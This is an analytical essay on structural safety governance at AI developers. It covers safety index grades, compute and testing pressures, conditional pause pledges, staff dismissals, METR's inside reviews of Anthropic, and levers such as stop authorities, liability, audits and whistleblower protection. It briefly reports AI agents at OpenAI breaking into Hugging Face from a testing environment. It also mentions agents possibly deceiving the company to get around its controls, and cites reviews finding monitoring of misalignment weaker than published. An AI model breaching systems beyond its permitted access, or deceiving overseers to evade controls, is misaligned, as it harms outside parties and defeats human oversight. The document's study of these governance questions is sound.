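The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reviewers urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's framework does give leaders that power, but the reviewers left out the board's power to reverse the leaders' decisions. The reviewers also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of executives, and called for an executive risk officer and an independent audit. They thought better of Anthropic, partly because it has a named officer and has committed to outside reviews of its risk reports.

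Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026. The indicators fall into six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. Experts graded only the areas they knew, against an absolute standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas.

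| | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 2.01 |

No company got better than a C+ overall. Small differences in score mean little, since the institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The overall score is also a crude measure of who can stop a model, because raising a company's governance grade by a full letter would raise its overall score by only a sixth of a point.

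The experts relied on public documents and on a survey that only five of the companies answered. The institute could not verify companies' claims about themselves, so a company that discloses more may look safer than it is. The institute also kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute had organized. That endorsement may be reasonable to want from a company, but it isn't a neutral measure of how the company runs its releases.

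The institute also concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. The index mostly measures structure as companies describe it on paper, so it can't be used to compare the effects of structure and culture.

### A fifth of the computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments, and at an AI company they compete for it with the people who build products. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

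The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing how much computing power the team got.

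The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10 per cent of the total after one year and 2.5 per cent after three.

Like the shuttle programme's safety staff, the Superalignment team depended on others for its resources. If it had controlled its own share of the chips, it would not have needed anyone to approve its requests. Leaders' values could explain the facts just as well as this structural explanation does, because leaders who cared more about the team's work could have approved the requests or given the team its own chips from the start.

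Outsiders know little about safety budgets. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies rarely disclose, for example, what they spend on protecting their models from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects that include alignment. The move is a real sacrifice for the company, but the number of employees doesn't show how much computing power they will have.

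### Less time to test

After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had rushed the safety tests into about a week and that the company had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days to examine a new model, compared with several months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

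OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. How much that helps depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a particular flaw and are equally likely to find it on any day. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/60),

which is about 95 per cent for 180 days but only 11 per cent for 7. If automation makes them ten times as fast, their chance in 7 days rises to 69 per cent. So faster tools can make up for much of the lost time, but a company that keeps shortening the tests as its tools improve will gain no safety from the tools.

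Rasmussen's model would predict shorter tests. But the newspapers relied largely on unnamed staff at one company, and a chief executive in a hurry could shorten tests without any pressure from investors.

Companies can also put off testing until their own staff are already using a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use.

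### Pledges that depend on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of its policy, adopted in 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

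Other companies had moved in the same direction. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's framework lets it relax requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively dropped its earlier commitments to pause, and Meta has weakened its own.

This is some of the best evidence for the structural thesis at AI companies. The four companies have different founders and owners, and their leaders' public statements suggest different views of the danger. It would be a coincidence if all these leaders had come to care less about safety at about the same time. The competition they all face is a simpler explanation, although the companies may also have copied one another.

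Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support slowing down or pausing if everyone did. The institute points out that none of them has committed to going first, and that nobody has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Racing and pausing could each be stable, as silence and reporting could in the maintenance crew. Even if every company is sincere, a promise to pause only if competitors do gives none of them a reason to go first.

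### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

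OpenAI had also paused training a few months earlier, but only after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's decision fits the structural thesis poorly. The company's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and it had committed to spending about $8 billion on computing every six weeks, whether or not it trained a new model. It can use much of that capacity for other work, including the smaller-scale research that continued, so the delay probably cost far less than that. But no published rule required the delay, and a chief executive who cared less about safety could have started training in November.

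Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The delay may also have benefited Anthropic. Amodei writes that many recruits choose the company because of its responsible practices, and some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for coordinated pacing. The founders' voting control also made it easier to risk annoying shareholders.

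As a smaller, experimental measure, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making models more capable. The delay could catch some dangers that a check before public release would miss, because a developer's newest model may help build the next one long before customers can use it. Two weeks may be too short, however, if some flaws take two months to find.

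The longer delay may also have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Outsiders also can't easily check when Anthropic would otherwise have begun. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

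A delay that depends on one person's judgment can end when that person changes their mind or leaves. If Anthropic made a similar choice while short of money or behind a competitor, that would be stronger evidence that leaders' values can withstand commercial pressure.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

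OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed safety team members "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reports. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations. OpenAI did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

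The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's new models. They offer a separate explanation for each case:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.
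- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

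Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that holds valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing the evidence. But OpenAI, unlike the researchers, hasn't given a specific account, so the researchers' former colleagues have little from the company to help them work out what is now forbidden.

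Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who don't know whether talking to an outside evaluator could get them fired have a reason to avoid doing so. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would be an easy structural change. They also asked it to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

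The known facts show that the people whose job was to examine a safety failure by OpenAI depended on OpenAI for that job. They don't establish that the company's structure silences safety staff. They are consistent with the company protecting its commercial interests, with its leaders having stopped trusting three individuals, and with ordinary enforcement of confidentiality rules.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

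METR's staff don't depend on an AI company for promotion. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic that show unusually clearly how much an outsider can find out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training were strong. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently. Non-public examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

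METR had much better access for its next project, which studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team spent 11 weeks at the company, read internal data on models and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

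Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered.

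*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one, which was less reassuring. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97.

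The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it said it was relying on what it expected from future models. METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone can't show that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also updated the threshold since its previous report, so Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether it had been met.

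*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's criticisms also don't read like those of a captured auditor.

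In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and agreed not to veto their published risk analysis. Of the six powers that make a technical authority independent, METR has three at least in part: it has its own funding, chooses its own staff and can see much of the data. It can't set Anthropic's standards, refuse an exception or stop a model. It can embarrass the company, which may be enough as long as Anthropic's leaders care what METR thinks of them.

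## Which structural changes at AI developers would matter most

The most useful structural change at AI developers would probably be a safety authority that can refuse a release and has no responsibility for sales. At Anthropic, most of the people who can block a release also answer for the company's revenue, and METR can look inside the company but has no power to block one. The authority would need its own computing power to test models, and outside evaluators who can see what it decides and why. Tying executives' pay to safety would probably do less, because nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to reward people for reducing it.

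The table compares nine structural changes. "Fair" evidence means that cases or studies from other industries point the same way but could have another explanation. The last column gives the cost to a company whose competitors don't make the same change. All the ratings are rough judgments.

| Lever | Mechanism it acts on | Evidence from other industries | How a company could game it | Who could reverse it | Cost of acting alone |
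|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred or safety-linked pay | Rewards for growth and speed | Fair that pay changes behaviour, weak that it prevents disasters | Choose targets that are easy to meet | The board | Medium: some recruits go elsewhere |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Capped losses | Good theory, few direct tests | Hide near misses or use small subsidiaries | Legislatures and courts | High, if a company insures voluntarily |
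| Authority to stop work | Specialists' dependence on managers | Fair | Call a new model a minor update | The chief executive, unless someone else controls the post | Medium: delayed releases |
| Reserved budget and computing power | Cost pressure | Fair | Count product work as safety work | The chief executive | Medium |
| Trustee or foundation control | Pressure from shareholders | Weak | Choose agreeable trustees and tell them little | At Anthropic, founders and staff together | Low until trustees block something |
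| Internal audit | Directors' reliance on executives for information | Weak | Let auditors check only paperwork | The board | Low |
| Protected reporting | Fear of speaking up | Fair | Interpret narrowly who has protection | Legislatures, where it is law | Low |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | The company's control of the evidence | Fair | Limit access or redact findings | The company, unless the law requires them | Low to medium |
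| Staged release | Tight coupling | Fair | Rush through the stages | The chief executive | Medium to high: lost sales |

### What the law already requires

Mild versions of several of these changes are already law. METR (2026) compares the rules in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, which all apply to companies that train very large models.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. The Act's underlying obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European AI Office power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*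 (2025).

The Code covers company structure in more detail than the American laws do. A company can satisfy the Code's rule on responsibilities by having a board committee oversee risk, an executive who doesn't run research or products monitor it, and someone such as a head of internal audit tell the board whether the safeguards are adequate. Management must also ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the Code sets no minimum amounts, and it doesn't require that the executive who monitors risk be able to stop a release. Companies are supposed to release a model only when all its systemic risks are acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but they decide for themselves what counts as acceptable.

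The Code's signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include incentives that discourage excessive risk, independence for staff who assess risks, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation. These are largely formal arrangements, so the rule about culture relies mostly on structure.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The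 AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company with $68 billion in revenue.

SB 53 holds companies to whatever they have promised, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new state office will receive the reports and can write further rules. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office got its first full-time employee in September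 and that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Developers can now register with the office, and the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the state laws may not last. Although companies can't repeal them, they can lobby for weaker ones, and Congress can override SB 53. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the state laws into a federal law that would replace them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

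### Pay

Banks have the most experience of deferring pay. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reports that several jurisdictions have lengthened their minimum deferral periods since March 2021. Some have also tightened the rules on cancelling or reclaiming bonuses. But Starling Insights notes that strict rules may deter recruits when competitors in other countries don't have them. An AI developer that acted alone would have the same problem, because its researchers could easily find work elsewhere.

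It is also unclear which safety measure an AI company should tie bonuses to. The number of safety tests a model passes is easy to count, but a company can raise it by choosing easier tests. BP had a clearer choice after Deepwater Horizon. It could add leaks to its bonus formula because a leak is a recognized step toward an explosion.

Share ownership would also outweigh most safety bonuses. If Anthropic made a tenth of a $240 million stock award depend on meeting a safety target, a founder who missed it would lose $24 million. A 0.12 per cent rise in the value of a $20 billion shareholding would make up that loss.

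Changes to pay could also help, though less. Companies could stop rewarding managers for meeting launch dates, which may work better than adding a safety bonus, according to the multitask model. They could also cancel a manager's unvested shares for specific acts that are easy to prove, such as releasing an AI model without a required test.

### Liability and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that when a small AI accident reaches court, the company should also pay for the risk of a much larger one. It would pay through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. Weil calls the larger risk uninsurable, since victims of a catastrophe could not collect what the company owed them, because it would run out of money or the legal system might not survive.

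Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in an accident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the company is worth $1.4 trillion, $8.6 trillion of that harm would have gone unpaid. The court would therefore order it to pay

0.001 × $8.6 trillion = $8.6 billion

on top of the $10 million. A company that expected such awards would have a reason to pay for safeguards against catastrophe, which limited liability otherwise weakens. Weil would also apply strict liability, which makes sense for AI, since a court would struggle to say what a careful developer would have done.

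The proposal has serious problems. Nobody knows how to estimate the 1 in 1,000. An estimate five times too low would still make the company pay $1.7 billion instead of nothing, but one five times too high would cost it $43 billion and might stop a worthwhile product. American courts would also resist such awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and this one is 860 times the loss. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, so legislatures would probably have to change the law.

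Weil's method also depends on small accidents coming before large ones. If a flaw caused no harm until it caused a catastrophe, there would be no earlier lawsuit in which to punish anyone. A company that could lose $8.6 billion over a minor accident would also have a strong reason to hide it.

A small developer couldn't pay such an award, so Weil would require insurance, with more coverage for systems that could do more harm. Cohen and colleagues favoured compulsory insurance for oil wells partly because an insurer has a reason to monitor the company. Operators of American nuclear plants already have to buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident at any plant, but the law caps the total they pay.

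Insurers would struggle to price AI risks or to tell careful developers from careless ones. If no insurer would offer cover, an insurance requirement would amount to a ban. Some people might welcome that, but a legislature should decide on a ban openly. Liability is attractive mainly because it applies to every company at once and executives can't reverse it.

### A stop authority and its resources

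A safety authority would do for AI models roughly what NASA's technical authority does for spacecraft. It would apply published standards, and the chief executive could appeal its decisions to the board. The authority would also need to cover training and internal use, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment.

The US Navy's submarine programme is the best precedent, though the Navy improved its designs and training at the same time. A company could weaken the authority by calling a new model a minor update or by appointing someone who rarely objects. A chief executive could also abolish it quickly.

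Trustees or a foundation could help protect a developer's safety authority by controlling who runs it. Anthropic's trust, for example, could appoint the authority's head, and no one could dismiss that person without the trust's agreement. Trustees have little ability to judge a model themselves, but they could do this narrower job well without being experts in AI. The dismissal of Sam Altman showed how easily staff and investors can defeat a board, but employees might object less to the trustees' control over this post than to the removal of a chief executive.

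The authority would also need computing power that nobody else could take away. The best evidence for protecting safety resources comes from the companies whose injury rates fell when they had more cash. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team shows how easily such a commitment can fail. A better commitment would specify a share of the company's current capacity, require the company to publish the amount used each quarter, and let the authority start experiments without asking permission. Outsiders would still have to check what counts as safety work, since making a chatbot more obedient may help sales as much as safety.

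Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 total $70.7 billion. Reserving 5 per cent of that for safety research would cost up to about $3.5 billion, though some of the money would have gone to safety research anyway. That is a lot for a company to spend when its competitors don't.

### Auditors inside the company

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, argued in a 2023 paper that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function. Internal auditors check whether a company's way of managing risk works, rather than testing models, and they report to the board instead of the chief executive. Schuett thinks they could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

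An auditor might review a company's last ten releases to check whether the safety tests finished before the release decision, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results, and whether directors heard about disagreements. This would be cheap, and it would help directors who otherwise learn only what executives choose to tell them.

Internal auditors would not help directors who don't want to know about safety problems. Large banks had internal auditors before the 2008 crisis. Auditors can also spend their time checking that forms are complete, much as people at the Texas City refinery ticked boxes and forgot the hazard. Auditors at an AI company would need enough technical knowledge to tell a good test from a poor one, and people with that knowledge are in demand elsewhere in the company.

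### Protection for people who report danger

SB 53 makes it safer for some employees to be the first to report a danger. A large developer has to provide an anonymous reporting channel, tell the employee each month what it has done about the report, and share reports with its directors every quarter. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that reporting contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

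The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds important gaps in those protections. Any employee can report a violation of the law, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents have protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It isn't clear who belongs to that group. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models. The danger also has to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property through a single incident, which is hard for an employee to judge in advance.

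The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. The employee can also sue, but a lawsuit takes time.

The protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak and colleagues described close contact with outside experts as essential to their work, but this part of the law wouldn't clearly protect that contact. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 may protect more reports, because one of its provisions bans retaliation without specifying who must receive the report.

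A company can also discourage reporting even if its written policy is good. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. The programme for pilots worked because it offered simple, nearly complete immunity. AI companies could offer something similar at little cost, for example by promising that anyone dismissed within two years of raising a safety concern will keep their unvested shares unless an outside arbitrator finds misconduct.

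### Outside evaluators

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2028, large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. But the auditor checks only whether the company has followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The company also chooses the auditor, as Boeing chose its certification engineers, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

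Government licensing could make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license and supervise auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar scheme. A regulator could go further by assigning an auditor to each company and collecting the fee itself.

METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that evaluators learn much more from working inside a company than from reading its reports. The EU's Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release, while some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days. The main drawback for a company is the risk that secrets will leak, which seems manageable because Anthropic has already voluntarily let METR work inside the company. But companies can withdraw voluntary access, which is a good reason to require it by law.

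### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release gives a company time to notice a problem before it affects many people. Suppose a flaw causes harm once every 10 million uses. If a small group of customers uses the model a million times a day, the first case will appear after about ten days on average. If the company releases the model to everyone at once and they use it a billion times a day, there will be about 100 cases on the first day.

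Anthropic did something like a staged release in 2026. It restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and later released a safer version to the public. Staging fits Perrow's advice to loosen coupling, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong.

Staged release works less well against deliberate misuse, since carefully chosen customers are unlikely to try to build a weapon. It also does nothing about a model that causes harm during training or internal use, and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A company under pressure could shorten each stage until nobody had time to learn anything. A company that stages its releases alone might also lose customers to competitors during the wait.

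### A hypothetical failed test

A hypothetical case shows why these changes work better together. A company requires its new model's filter to block 99 per cent of attempts to get help with making a biological weapon. A week before launch, testers find it blocks only 95 per cent. The engineers who built the filter think the attempts that got through would have been of little use to anyone. The testers think there is an even chance the flaw is serious. Fixing it properly would take six weeks and cost $600 million in lost business.

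Suppose a serious flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does $200 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $50 billion. If the chance of such a flaw is 50 per cent, the expected harm from launching is 0.5 × 0.01 × $200 billion, or $1 billion. The company's share is only $250 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society but not for the company.

Under present arrangements, an advisory group recommends a delay while the engineers adjust the filter until it blocks 99 per cent of the same attempts. The chief executive sees a passing score and a competitor about to launch, and approves the release. The directors could step in, but they hear about the failure only after the release. One of the testers could report the danger to California's attorney general, who has no clear mandate to act unless the company has broken the law. If the adjusted filter still failed, the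 company could lower its standard to 95 per cent and publish its reasons after the launch.

Now suppose a safety authority can refuse the release but has no computing power of its own. It can't tell whether the filter has improved or whether the engineers have only fitted it to the old test. If it refuses on suspicion, the chief executive may win an appeal to the board. If the suspicion is wrong, the authority will find it harder to refuse next time.

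If the company instead reserves computing power for testers but gives no one the authority to delay the launch on safety grounds, the testers can try 1,000 new attacks over the weekend. A filter that met the standard would let about 10 through, but this one lets through 40. The testers are now 90 per cent sure that the flaw is serious, which raises the company's expected loss from launching to $450 million. That is still less than the cost of a delay, so a chief executive who considers only the company's interests will launch.

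Outside evaluators might not be enough by themselves either. Suppose the company would lose $300 million in business if the evaluators reported that it had launched after a failed test. With the original $250 million, the total would be $550 million, slightly less than the delay would cost.

With all three levers, the testers run the new attacks, the authority refuses the release based on the results, and the evaluators confirm the results to the board if the chief executive appeals. The launch is delayed by six weeks. Evaluators and reserved computing power would have been enough without the authority, because the expected loss would have been $750 million. But with only those two levers, the chief executive would have launched anyway if the delay had cost $1 billion, whereas the authority's refusal doesn't depend on that calculation.

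This time, the authority and the computing power would also have been enough without the evaluators. The evaluators matter more over several launches, because they can reveal that the company has replaced the head of the authority or quietly lowered the standard. Good tests can also prevent a needless delay. If only 8 of the new attacks had got through, the authority could have approved the launch on time and saved the company $600 million.

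### How AI differs from oil and aviation

Airlines have learned from decades of crashes and thousands of confidential reports a year. AI developers have had few serious accidents, and the new reporting rules may miss some of the most useful incidents. SB 53 mostly requires companies to report incidents that involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The EU's Code is better here because it asks companies to report serious cyberattacks involving their models within five days, even if nobody gets hurt.

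AI also has no settled measures of danger. An air traffic controller can count the times two planes came too close, but nobody knows which test results come before an AI catastrophe. Any single measure would be easy to game. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* argues that the Code makes gaming harder by tying each detailed requirement to a general duty to keep risk acceptable. A company that passed every test but left a known danger in place would still be in breach, although this helps only if the regulator can recognize the danger.

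AI also changes so quickly that a test for a model can become too easy within months, while a standard for a pressure valve may remain useful for decades. A safety authority therefore has to revise its standards often, and each revision is a chance to weaken them. A company could let the authority tighten a standard immediately but require public notice and an outside opinion before anyone loosens one.

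These differences support the view that shared values matter most where people's work can't be measured. The management scholar William Ouchi argued in 1979 that if an organization can't measure people's results or the quality of their work, it has to rely on choosing and training people who share its goals. Much AI safety work fits that description. If a researcher notices odd behaviour in a model and decides not to investigate, nobody will know. The diplomats in New York also differed most when nobody enforced the parking rules.

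Ouchi's argument counts strongly against safety bonuses, because they need something to measure. It counts less against a stop authority, reserved computing power or protected reporting, which give people who already care about safety the means to act. Shared values are also hard to maintain in a fast-growing company. If an AI developer doubles its staff every year, at most an eighth of its employees will have been there for three years. The rest will have learned its values mostly from how it treats people who raise doubts, and the company can change that treatment through its rules on dismissal, promotion and shares.
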